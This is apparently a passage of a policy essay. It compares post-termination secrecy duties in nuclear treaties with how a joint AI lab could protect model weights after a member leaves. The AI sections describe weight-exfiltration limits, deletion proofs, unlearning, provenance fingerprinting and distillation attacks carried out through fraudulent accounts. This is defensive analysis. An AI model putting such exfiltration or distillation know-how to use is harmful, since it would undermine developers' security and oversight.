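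Immobilising British-owned plutonium that carries American conditions would not necessarily end those conditions. They would continue until recovering the plutonium became impracticable, which depends on the solid form it is in and how it is buried. Euan Hutton, Sellafield's chief executive, expects immobilisation to take decades. Some of this plutonium may well still be at Sellafield when the US-British agreement expires at the end of 2050.

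## Confidentiality duties after a shared project ends

After Britain left Euratom, new inspectors could still count the plutonium at Sellafield. Confidential information is harder to control. Suppose country A sent country B a 40-page fuel design along with the fuel. When their treaty ends, B has the original, scans on two servers, its own test report quoting the main dimensions, and a dozen engineers who have worked from the design for years. B can return the original and delete the scans, but it would have to redact its report, and it can't make the engineers forget the design.

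Returning the design also proves little, because A cannot tell how many other copies exist. A missing kilogram of plutonium shows up in the accounts, but copying a file leaves nothing missing. A could ask to search B's computers, but B would be very unlikely to let a former partner look through everything else on them.

After a shared project ends, governments can protect its information in four ways, and most projects use more than one. They can require a former partner to keep protecting what it received, demand that it return or destroy the information, bind individual scientists and officials to secrecy for life, and forbid anyone from passing the information to outsiders.

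### Protecting what a partner already has

The 1998 International Space Station agreement, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), contains a simple version of the first tool. Its partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states. A partner that hands over sensitive data marks it with a notice of who may use it and for what. The receiving state must follow the notice and make its contractors do the same. Under Article 19(6), a state that leaves still owes these duties for data transferred before its exit, unless the partners agree otherwise in a withdrawal agreement. The withdrawal article, also published as JAXA's *Article 28 Withdrawal* (1998), confirms this and sets no end date.

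The agreement itself restricts only marked data, so if an engineer forgets the notice in year 3, a former partner may face no restriction on the drawing in year 30. Both provisions also cover only withdrawal. If all the partners ended the agreement together, which is more likely once the station reaches the end of its life, they would have to rely on Article 70 of the Vienna Convention or write new terms.

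The 2006 agreement for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners are building in France, has a broader clause. Under Article 26(3), as published by EUR-Lex, withdrawal does not affect "any continuing right, obligation, or legal situation" created by carrying out the agreement. The wording matches Article 70(1)(b) except for the added "continuing", which slightly supports the broad reading of Article 70, though one treaty's wording does not settle what another means.

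ITER's annex on intellectual property is more explicit. Its rights and obligations "subsist" after the agreement ends or a member leaves, as do the licences that members have granted one another. A departing member therefore keeps its duties and its access to much of the technology.

The organisation that runs the project is the weak point. Members and their companies give it confidential information under separate confidentiality arrangements, and it must pay for any damage caused by misusing that information. But the agreement provides for the organisation's dissolution, and under Article 15 members are not liable for its obligations. If a company's trade secret leaked from the archives ten years after the dissolution, the company might have a good claim but nobody to bring it against. The founders of any joint lab that holds its members' secrets, including an AI lab, would need to name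 a successor to take over both the archive and the liability.

### The holding clause in the Urenco treaties

In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed a treaty at Almelo to develop gas centrifuges together, a project that led to the company Urenco. Gas centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to separate its isotopes. A centrifuge plant that makes reactor fuel can also make uranium for bombs, so the partners' secrecy rules serve nonproliferation as well as business.

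*Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1971) contains a treaty that a state can leave on a year's notice once the treaty has been in force for ten years. If a state leaves, Article XVII requires "appropriate provision" for continued safeguards and protection of classified information. Until the parties agree on that provision, the existing articles on secrecy, peaceful use and safeguards stay in force.

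The clause is well drafted because it removes the incentive to stall. If the Netherlands gave notice and the talks failed, the old secrecy rules would still bind it from the day it left until the deadlock ended. The states can also wait to write the permanent terms until they know which secrets still matter. Nobody has tested the clause, since the Dutch Treaty Database's *collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process* (1970) records no termination.

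France joined the manufacturing side of the project through a treaty signed at Cardiff in 2005. The treaty, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007), has the same holding clause and also keeps in place the national agencies that enforce secrecy. Their continuing duties include promptly reporting any loss or suspected leak to the other agencies, investigating it, and saying what they have done to prevent another.

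While either treaty is in force, a government may not use information it has received for anything except the collaboration, but neither treaty lists this rule among the articles that survive. A state that left would have to keep classified centrifuge designs secret and could not help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire such weapons, but it might be free to use the designs in its own enrichment business. The omission may be deliberate, because each founder had developed centrifuges before 1970 and would have been reluctant to give up its own industry in order to leave.

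Enforcement is also weak. Any government in a dispute can ask for arbitration, "unless any other Contracting Party objects on security grounds". Almost every dispute about centrifuge secrets involves security, so the exception could cover most cases in which a state would want arbitration.

### Centrifuge secrets in the United States

When Urenco planned an American plant, it had to show classified designs to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to get a licence. For the licensing stage, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding Protection of Information transferred into the United States of America* (1990) required the commission to protect the designs at least as well as the Europeans did and limited their use to peaceful purposes. But it lasted only one year and had no survival clause.

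The governments extended the agreement in April 1991. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Renewal of the Agreement regarding the Protection of Information* (1993) records a renewal that entered into force on 7 July 1992. If the project had collapsed and the agreement had lapsed, the designs would still have been in the commission's files. American secrecy law would probably have protected the designs, but the European governments would have had to rely on Article 70 to argue that the United States still owed them that protection.

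A fuller agreement followed in Washington on 24 July 1992. The text in the German law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992*, 1994) treats secrets built into a centrifuge or its components as classified information, just like secrets on paper. Its peaceful-use pledge also covers classified data that the American plant generates, as long as any of the four governments has jurisdiction over the data. The agreement has been in force since February 1995, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement regarding the establishment, construction and operation of a Uranium Enrichment installation* (1992).

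The governments and France signed another agreement in Paris in 2011 to cover later American plants. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement regarding the Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations* (2012) keeps the duties on secrecy, use and retransfer in force after termination while any covered technology, material or equipment remains in the United States or under its control. The Almelo and Cardiff clauses, by contrast, do not preserve the limits on use.

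The duties can also end earlier, if the governments agree that the "material, equipment, or components" are no longer usable. This list omits technology. If the governments agreed that the last centrifuge was scrap while the drawings were still in a safe, the United States could argue that its duties over the drawings had ended too, because the clause makes such an agreement an alternative end point for all the surviving articles. The Europeans could reply that scrapping a machine does not make its design any less secret. They would have the stronger argument about purpose, but the wording supports the United States.

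### Return and destruction

Australia, Britain and the United States chose a stricter approach for AUKUS, their plan to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Their *Agreement for cooperation related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) entered into force on 17 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AUKUS Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). The agreement runs until the end of 2075, but any of the three countries can terminate it with a year's notice.

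If one government terminates the agreement or materially breaches it, each of the others can demand the return or destruction of the information, material and equipment it supplied. If Australia terminated, for example, Britain and the United States could demand this for everything they had sent. If the United States terminated, Britain could use this article to recover its secrets from Australia, but the United States could not. No government gains this right when the agreement expires in 2075.

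The article does not specify how a government would prove it had destroyed a file. The three governments seem to have understood that return would not be enough, because they also kept a long list of secrecy duties in force with no end date. These duties cover information "derived from" what a partner supplied, so they would protect an Australian test report that relied on an American design. In the example of A and B, such a rule would settle whether B's own report is protected.

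A more reliable method is to withhold the secret, because a partner can't leak what it never learned. Under the AUKUS agreement, Australia receives its reactor fuel inside complete, welded power units, and the partners may not exchange important information about enrichment or reprocessing.

Certificates can make a duty to return material somewhat more useful. The Atomic Energy Commission (1974), which then ran the US nuclear programme, included such a requirement in an agreement with another agency. When the work ended, the other agency had to hand over all classified matter except what the commission let it keep. For anything it kept, it had to sign a certificate listing the items, the conditions and, if known, the period. The security rules continued to apply to those items.

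A certificate makes a later dispute easier to decide, though it cannot prove that no other copies exist. If an unlisted document turns up in B's files in year 40, A only has to show that B's certificate was false. Without the certificate, B could claim that A had always known about the document.

Remaining partners may need information from a partner that leaves. Canada supplies essential parts of the Space Station, so if it withdraws, it must promptly give the United States any drawings, software and documentation the United States requests to keep those parts running. An exit clause that dealt only with secrecy could leave the remaining partners with equipment they did not know how to repair.

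### Secrecy duties on individuals

The most direct way to protect information that people remember after a project ends is to bind them to secrecy. Article 194 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) requires officials, contractors and anyone else who learns classified information through Euratom to keep it secret, "even after such duties or relations have ceased". The duty has no time limit. Each member state must treat a violation as an offence under its own secrecy laws. It must also prosecute any violator within its jurisdiction if the European Commission or another member state concerned asks it to.

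This is likely to deter a retired engineer more than a promise between governments, which could lead only to arbitration between states and not to his prosecution. But it works only if a state is willing and able to prosecute. If a member left Euratom, its duty to prosecute on request would probably end too, unless the exit terms or its own law preserved a similar duty. A former official who lived there might then be bound by a rule that no local court would enforce.

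Inspectors also learn secrets. The 1971 agreement on Tarapur, published by the IAEA, barred the agency from publishing or passing on what it learned there without the consent of the state concerned. The agreement expired in 1993, and no clause continued that duty. India still had some protection because the IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets, and that rule did not depend on India's agreement with the United States.

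Two cases show what such duties can and cannot do.

During the Second World War, Britain moved part of its atomic research to Montreal, where British, Canadian and refugee European scientists worked on reactors and plutonium. Several had come from France, including the physicist Lew Kowarski and the chemist Bertrand Goldschmidt. In 1943 the American and British leaders agreed at Quebec not to pass atomic information to third parties without each other's consent. This put the French scientists in an awkward position, because France was a third party. In Ottawa in 1944, some of them told Charles de Gaulle about the bomb project, before the Americans had told him anything.

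After the war, most of the French group went home and joined France's new atomic energy commission. Kowarski led the construction of the first French reactor, which started up in December 1948. A year later, Goldschmidt, who had worked on plutonium extraction in North America, led the team that first extracted plutonium in France. France tested its first nuclear bomb in 1960.

It is hard to say how much time Montreal saved France. French scientists were among the leaders in the field in 1939 and might have reached the same results later on their own. No rule about documents could have kept the knowledge out of France. The governments would have had to stop the scientists from working in their field at home, which would have been hard to enforce and to justify to people who had contributed some of the original ideas.

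In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. He helped translate German documents on an advanced centrifuge, and in December 1975 he left for Pakistan with stolen designs and lists of suppliers. Pakistan used them to build its enrichment programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

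The Almelo treaty was in force throughout and none of its members had left, but its duties did not bind Pakistan. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence of attempting to obtain secret information and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not properly served him with the summons. A lifelong duty like the one in Article 194 would not have changed the outcome, because it covers only people whom a member state can bring to court.

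The Cardiff treaty's access rules are more relevant to a case like this. Nobody from outside the four countries may see information graded confidential or above unless the joint committee agrees, and cleared staff may see only what they need to know. Such rules would also exclude many honest foreign scientists. Still, the most damaging leak in Urenco's history happened while the project was running, and a better exit clause would not have stopped it.

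### Keeping information from third parties

The AUKUS partners may not give one another's information to any other country, organisation or foreign national unless all of them agree in writing, and this ban survives termination. The 2011 centrifuge agreement is stricter on one point, since the United States may send centrifuge technology only to a party, and French technology only back to France. The ITER agreement is much looser, with the general aim of spreading the results, though it forbids transfers to third parties for weapons or other non-peaceful purposes.

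A ban on disclosure can conflict with inspection. The AUKUS partners have agreed to protect naval reactor secrets from disclosure to the IAEA, while ensuring that Australia can give the agency the other information and access it is owed. They must agree on written procedures for this before Australia provides anything. Both the duty to keep these secrets from inspectors and Australia's duty to accept safeguards continue after termination.

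A member that leaves a treaty may itself become a third party. This was the issue in the dispute over the Treaty on Open Skies, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military sites. Every member could obtain the images from any flight. The United States left on 22 November 2020. Most of the remaining members were its NATO allies, so Russia feared that they would photograph Russian bases and pass the images to Washington, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States.

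Russia asked the remaining members for written guarantees that they would not share the data. They did not give assurances that satisfied Russia, and the allies maintained that the treaty already regulated the use of data. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would leave as well, and its withdrawal took effect that December.

Russia's concern was reasonable because, although the treaty restricted the images to members and to the treaty's purposes, Russia could not check what allied governments told one another in private. The other members could fairly answer that a second promise would be no easier to verify than the first. Russia may also have wanted a reason to leave, since it had long-standing disputes with other members over flight restrictions.

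The negotiators could have narrowed the argument by stating in the text that a former member counts as a third party for all data collected after its exit, and by requiring members to log who received each image. The log would have made routine sharing harder to hide or excuse, though it would not have exposed a deliberate secret transfer.

### What the agreements preserve

| Agreement | Duty that continues | What it covers | How long | Remedy |
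|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station, 1998 | Follow the sender's limits on use and disclosure | Marked data and goods transferred before withdrawal | No end date, unless the exit terms differ | Consultation, then arbitration or mediation if the partners agree |
| ITER, 2006 | Keep confidences and honour licences | Intellectual property and marked confidential information | No end date in the treaty; each confidentiality arrangement sets its own extent | The organisation pays for its own misuse; otherwise consultation and mediation |
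| Almelo, 1970 | Protect secrets | Classified information, documents and equipment | Until the parties agree on new terms | Arbitration, subject to a security objection; the article is not on the surviving list |
| Cardiff, 2005 | Protect secrets, and report and investigate losses | Classified information, documents and equipment | Until the parties agree on new terms | Prosecution where the loss occurred; arbitration as under Almelo |
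| Paris, 2011 | Protect secrets, limit their use and control retransfers | Centrifuge technology and related information in the United States | While covered items remain under US control, or until the parties agree they are unusable | Prosecution where the violation occurred |
| AUKUS, 2024 | Protect secrets, limit their use and keep them from third parties | Information supplied, and information derived from it | No end date | Return or destruction after a breach or termination by another party; disputes by consultation only |
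| Euratom Treaty, Article 194 | Individuals keep secrets after leaving their posts | Classified facts, documents and objects | No end date | Criminal prosecution by a member state; a case before the EU's Court of Justice against a member that fails in its duties |

Euratom's members can bring one another before the EU's Court of Justice for failing to carry out the Euratom Treaty, and the court's judgments are binding. Under the other six agreements, a state cannot take a secrecy dispute to a binding tribunal if another party objects on security grounds. Governments may be right to avoid binding tribunals for these disputes, since a hearing about a leaked design could spread the design further. But under those agreements an injured state can only turn to diplomacy, seek a prosecution in another country's courts, or refuse to share anything more, a threat that has little force once the project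 is over.

### Permanent secrecy or a fixed term?

The history of centrifuges supports secrecy without an end date. Khan took centrifuge designs in 1975. A 20-year duty to protect them would have ended in 1995, but Libya was still buying centrifuges based on this technology in the late 1990s. A patient buyer could also wait for an announced end date to pass.

Plutonium chemistry, however, shows a problem with lifelong secrecy duties. What Goldschmidt learned in the 1940s was among the most closely guarded information in the world, but governments published much of the chemistry of reprocessing at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. A lifelong ban would soon have kept scientists from discussing information that anyone could read in a library. Article 194 partly avoids this problem because it covers only information that is "subject to a security system". Once a government lawfully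 declassifies a fact, the duty to keep it secret should lapse.

Secrecy is also expensive. Under the Cardiff treaty, officials must register documents graded secret or above separately and check them every year. Secrecy requires vetting people and guarding buildings as well. These costs are easier to bear while a project is earning money than 30 years after it has closed, when the officials responsible may not know what the documents are for.

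No single term would have suited both technologies, and the negotiators could not have known which secret would become outdated sooner. For information about how to build something dangerous, regular review is therefore better than a fixed date or permanent secrecy. The duty would continue by default, and officials would have to decide, perhaps every ten years, whether it was still needed. A fixed term makes more sense for commercial information, which loses its value more predictably and does less harm if disclosed early.

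Review requires someone with the authority to release information. Under the Cardiff treaty, a government may not lower a document's classification without the consent of the state it came from. A committee directs how to classify the project's own results, and its decisions must be unanimous. The holding clause does not expressly preserve that committee, so after the project ended, some results could stay secret simply because nobody had the power to declassify them.

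Safety information should be treated separately, because people outside the project may be hurt if they do not receive it. The Space Station partners normally exchange safety data without restrictions, although they can still mark detailed designs to restrict their use. Once ITER closes, the host must give the other members all relevant information from the decommissioning, whether published or not. This duty helps governments but does not entitle the public to see the information.

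Under the AUKUS agreement, Australia is responsible for the submarines' spent fuel and radioactive waste, and it must indemnify Britain and the United States against most nuclear risks from what they supply. Both duties continue after the agreement ends. Australians could therefore be paying for an accident in the 2080s involving a reactor whose design they were not allowed to see.

The governments should not publish the whole design, since an enemy could use it to find and attack the submarines. But the public does not need the design to know how much radiation escaped, what waste is in storage, or whether an independent regulator considers the site safe. The agreement already allows the partners to share secrets needed for regulation. The governments could give the technical details to regulators with security clearance and require them to publish their findings for as long as the waste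 lasts.

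## How AI model weights differ from nuclear material

A supplier like A can keep conditions on its fuel for decades because nuclear material is fairly easy to track. It comes in measurable quantities, it stays where people put it, and reactors use it up. Making more takes large, expensive plants, and plutonium bred from supplied fuel can be traced back to the supplier through the accounts. Model weights lack most of these properties and in some ways are closer to the fuel design that B's engineers copied and remembered.

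Suppose one of the eight members of a joint lab leaves with a copy of the lab's best model on its servers. The other seven want the departing member either to delete the copy or to keep it under agreed restrictions, and they want to be able to check that it complies.

### Quantity, location and use

Weights have a definite size. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. But an inspector cannot tell from a file's size how many copies exist. As with B's scans of the fuel design, finding the original intact does not show whether there are other copies.

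AI models are easier to locate during training than afterwards. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most AI computing) to train, but only a few to run. Inspectors could find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its power supply alone, but a single rack of servers running a stolen model would look like any other rack.

A reactor eventually consumes its fuel, but running a model doesn't change its weights, however many times it is run. A duty that lasted as long as the weights existed would have no natural end, and nobody could confirm that the weights no longer existed.

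Weights most resemble plutonium in being expensive to produce, at least while a model is new. Most organisations cannot afford to train a leading model, so denying them a copy also denies them the capability. This protection shrinks as training gets cheaper.

### Counting what leaves the building

A lab can make up for some of these problems by limiting what leaves its data centre. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing model outputs, explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than that, whatever the method. Under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who used the whole allowance would need 100 days to take a one-terabyte model. Text also compresses better than weights, so a lab can compress its legitimate traffic and set a lower cap. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also recommends requiring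 every message that leaves the server to match an incoming request.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable state attackers, includes such limits. Under the draft, weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single facility and isolated even from the rest of the lab's closed network. A physical limit on bandwidth prevents the weights from leaving by cable, so any large transfer has to go on encrypted disks. An inspector could count those disks much as the IAEA counts fuel casks.

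*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the most promising way to monitor every use of a model is to keep its weights in a few monitored places, with security that the developer's staff cannot defeat.

These controls produce something like a nuclear account, but only if they have worked without a break since the lab trained the model. If the founders give each member its own copy, they have to watch eight buildings instead of one. A cap on outgoing data also does little to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the output of the lab's model. Ten gigabytes of English text contains roughly 2.5 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process.

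### What a member can prove about deletion

If the departing member agrees to delete its copy, it will have trouble proving that it did. Barnett warns that a state might be unable to show others that it had deleted every copy of a known model, even if it had. Several techniques can prove narrower claims.

A proof of erasure tests one machine. Suppose the member's server has two terabytes of storage. The inspector fills it with two terabytes of random data and then asks for all of it back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a correct answer means the server had no room left for the weights. The test cannot detect a hidden drive in the server, or a copy of the weights made on another machine the day before.

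Hardware attestation tests what a chip is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses the key to sign a report on the software it has loaded. An inspector can check the signature to confirm that the chip runs only approved code, such as code that wipes the weights on command. Thiergart and colleagues find gaps in current chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and commercial chips are not designed to resist physical attack. This is a serious weakness when the suspect is a state that owns the building and can take the chips apart. Attestation also provides no information about chips that never report.

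Encrypting the weights and splitting the key before a member leaves can prevent it from using its copy afterward. The lab divides the key into eight shares, one per member, so that unlocking the model takes at least five members. When one leaves, the other seven re-encrypt their own copy and destroy their old shares. The departing member then can't decrypt its file unless it secretly obtained four other shares first. However, ordinary chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a member that has run it on its own machines may have captured an unencrypted copy.

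Certified deletion uses quantum physics to rule out copying. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) proposes a scheme in which Alice sends Bob an encrypted message as quantum states, which nobody can copy without knowing what they are. Bob deletes the message by making a measurement that destroys the information, and sends Alice the result as a certificate. If the certificate is valid, he cannot read the message even if he later gets the key.

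A server cannot prove that it has deleted ordinary digital data. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that copying leaves no trace, so the server cannot show that it kept no backup, and *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. A lab could in principle send its weights in quantum form, but the member would have to convert them into ordinary numbers to run the model on ordinary chips, and could then copy the numbers. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) offers a theoretical way around this, in which a quantum server computes on data that stay encrypted and later proves that it has deleted them. Nobody has a quantum computer that could run a terabyte-sized model this way.

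The practical techniques each examine a particular machine, chip or key, so they cannot show the other seven members that no copy exists elsewhere. Their best evidence therefore comes from records made before the exit. If these show that the departing member only ever ran the model inside a monitored enclave, its claim to have no copy is credible. But if it held an unencrypted copy for ten years, watching it wipe a server would provide almost no evidence that it had kept no others. Barnett argues that it would cost governments far less to avoid training dangerous models than to contain them afterwards, but a lab that exists to build advanced models could follow that advice only partly.

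### Models made from the model

Even if the member deletes its copy of the joint model, it may keep other models it made with that copy. Suppose it made three. It made the first by fine-tuning, continuing the joint model's training briefly on its own hospital records. It made the second by merging the joint model with a national model, averaging the two sets of weights. It made the third by distillation, training a small new model on the joint model's answers to a million questions.

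The fine-tuned model is mostly the joint model with slightly changed weights, and the merged model mixes the joint model's weights with those of other models. The distilled model contains none of the joint model's weights, but it has learned some of the same abilities, often with little computing power. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its parent's capabilities and took about 3 percent as much computing power to train. Because DistilBERT is a small language model from 2019, it is only a rough guide to how much computing power distillation would save on a frontier model.

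The nuclear rule on produced material covers whatever a state makes by using supplied material, through later generations. Applied literally, it would cover all three models. But physics limits what a reactor can produce, and the operator can measure it. A language model produces letters, medical advice and software, some of which ends up on the internet, where other companies collect it as training data. A rule covering everything anyone made with the joint model would eventually reach developers who had never heard of the lab.

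The proportionality rule for nuclear mixtures does not apply to model weights either. If 30 percent of a merged model comes from the joint model, it does not follow that 30 percent of its abilities do. The ability that most worries the other members, such as breaking into computer systems, might remain almost intact after the merger or disappear.

The departing member might offer to keep the model but remove the joint lab's contribution, a process researchers call unlearning. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) argues that a model's outputs cannot prove that unlearning worked if the developer trained the model by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps. An edited model can pass every test of its answers while its earlier layers still contain the information.

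The paper achieves exact forgetting for models computed by fixed formulas. But where the guarantee covers every weight, the models are weak, classifying fewer than half the images correctly on a standard test. The experiments also did not include language models. A more reliable remedy would be to retrain from a version of the model saved before the joint lab's weights or data went in.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

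An inspector with access to two models' weights can compare them directly for signs that one model was derived from the other. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, whereas models trained separately from random starting points have unrelated weights. A merged model may show a fainter resemblance. The comparison would miss a distilled model that started from its own random weights. Someone could also disguise a copied model by rearranging its internal units so that the weights no longer line up but the answers stay the same, though a careful inspector can look for this.

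Outsiders usually have to judge a model's origin from its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test based on the finding that a fine-tuned model's outputs tend to stay closer to its parent's than to those of unrelated models. The test reached 90 to 95 percent precision, the share of flagged models that are real descendants, and 80 to 90 percent recall, the share of real descendants that it flags. At the midpoints of those ranges, testing a group that included 100 real descendants would flag about 85 of them and about seven unrelated models.

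That is accurate enough to justify asking for an inspection, but an arbitrator should want more evidence before finding a state in breach. The figures also apply to light changes such as fine-tuning, not to distillation. If investigators tested thousands of models and only a few were real descendants, a larger share of their accusations would be false.

Newer methods are designed to make the fingerprint harder to lose. *Stemma* (2026) notes that signals based on particular answers can shift when someone changes the prompts or adapts the model, so it sorts answers into a limited set of decisions and compares those. It reports more consistent results than earlier methods across several model families. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the training data. Language models tend to memorise examples from late in training better than earlier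 ones, so a descendant's behaviour retains a trace of its parent's training order. For a joint lab to use this test, someone would have to keep a record of that order for as long as the duty lasted, even after the lab closed.

A lab can also plant a mark in a model. It can train the model to memorise a random string and later check whether a suspect model has memorised the same string. Or it can add a watermark, a secret statistical pattern in the words the model produces, which may carry over to another model trained on enough of the first model's text. But a member leaving a joint lab may have helped design the mark, and would then know what to remove.

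*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that inspectors may need to know a model's training history as well as how it behaves. For a distilled model, that history may be the only good evidence of its origin. Z.ai's GLM-5, a Chinese model, often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give this little weight because GLM-5 could have picked up the habit from AI-written text on the web.

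### Distillation by rivals

Companies that suspect distillation therefore look mainly at their own access logs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax generated over 13 million of those exchanges.

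That September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) made a broader accusation, alleging that six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. It describes a grey market of resellers that hide their customers' identities. The three US agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the cost of the data the company obtained this way.

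The general charge is plausible and fits Anthropic's account, but some details are unreliable. The agencies say DeepSeek's activity took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet their list of the models it distilled includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until the end of September 2025.

Access logs also don't show whether users pass the model's answers to someone else. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that companies may be able to stop direct attacks but have no good defense against a rival that buys conversations from third parties. A state that had left a joint lab could likewise buy the model's answers from users in the seven remaining countries.

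### Where a duty over derivatives should stop

The duty should cover fine-tuned and merged models, because they contain the joint lab's weights and an inspector has a reasonable chance of recognising them. It should also cover a distilled model if the developer deliberately collected the joint model's outputs to train it. It should not cover ordinary outputs, or a model trained on public text that happened to include some of them.

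A member could try to escape this rule by distilling the distilled model, perhaps through a friendly company. The nuclear rule on later generations would help by keeping each new model covered as long as its developer knew where the training data came from. That knowledge would often be hard to prove, and a state that refused to open its training records could probably get away with a violation.

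Restrictions on derivative models still need an end point. Safeguards on uranium end when it has been diluted so much that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. The closest equivalent for a derivative model would be a finding that it can do nothing dangerous that freely available models cannot already do. Experts would disagree about how to test this, but the standard would at least release a model once restricting it no longer protected anyone.

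### How fast the secret loses value

The weights stop giving the lab an advantage over a particular rival once the rival can afford to train an equally good model. Suppose that matching the joint model costs C today and that this cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it is C/g^t. Setting this equal to the rival's budget, B, gives:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If C is $10 billion and B is $10 million, the cost has to fall a thousandfold. That takes about 6.3 years if g is 3, and 2.7 years if g is 13.

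Ten billion dollars is high for a single training run. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, cost $490 million. Newer models may have cost more, since Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year.

But the final run is a small part of the expense. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about 10 percent went to the final training runs of released models. The shares at two much smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 23 and 12 percent. The rest went to work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A rival that already knows what works can skip much of this work, and a former member of the lab would know a great deal. For such a rival, $500 million may be a better value for C than $10 billion. So a lab that protected its weights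 but let its training methods leak would shorten its lead.

Estimates of g vary even more. The 13-fold figure, from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measures the fall in the cost of using AI to reach a given benchmark score, not in the cost of training a model. The cost falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

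The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability falls 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold, though its author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of algorithmic progress of roughly 3- to 4-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a 16- to 60-fold annual decline among models from 2023 to 2025. This last estimate is the most relevant in principle, because it measures how little computing power a follower needs to reach a level that others have already reached, but the 60-fold figure depends on subjectively chosen weightings.

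These estimates cover improvements in software and data. AI chips also deliver about 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's trends page, and the two gains multiply. Software gains of 2, 3, 10 and 50 times a year therefore cut total costs by factors of about 3, 4.5, 15 and 75 a year.

| Cost today and rival's budget | g = 3 | g = 4.5 | g = 15 | g = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
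| $10 billion and $10 million | 6.3 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| $10 billion and $1 billion | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| $500 million and $10 million | 3.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.4 years | 0.9 years |

The formula assumes that g is constant and the same for everyone. Some improvements save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones, so a rival with $10 million may not get their full benefit and could need longer than the table suggests. Distillation, by contrast, shortens the time needed. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU trailed the frontier by a year or less, which is near the short end of the table's range. But that comparison relies partly on benchmarks, and developers can tune small models to score well on those without matching a large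 model's wider abilities.

The period starts when the lab trains the model, not when a member leaves. If the departing member's copy were already three years old, many rivals could probably afford to train an equally capable model. By contrast, the centrifuge designs that Khan took in 1975 still had buyers more than 20 years later. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon when it was new can still do so after rivals have caught up, and the formula gives no end date for that risk.

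## Which duties over AI weights should outlive a joint lab

The commercial value of a joint lab's weights fades, but their dangers may not, so the founders would need different rules for each. The published plans offer few models for such rules, because most describe in detail how to join and govern a lab but include little about how to leave one.

### What the proposals provide for exit

*Building CERN for AI*, published by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a detailed plan for a European "CERN for AI". Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would see only less sensitive work. Trusted companies could license the weights of models too risky to publish. A member that passed on technology without permission could lose its votes, then its access, and finally its membership. But the chapter on membership has no rule about what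 an expelled member would still owe. Without one, expelling a member for leaking technology would also release it from the lab's rules.

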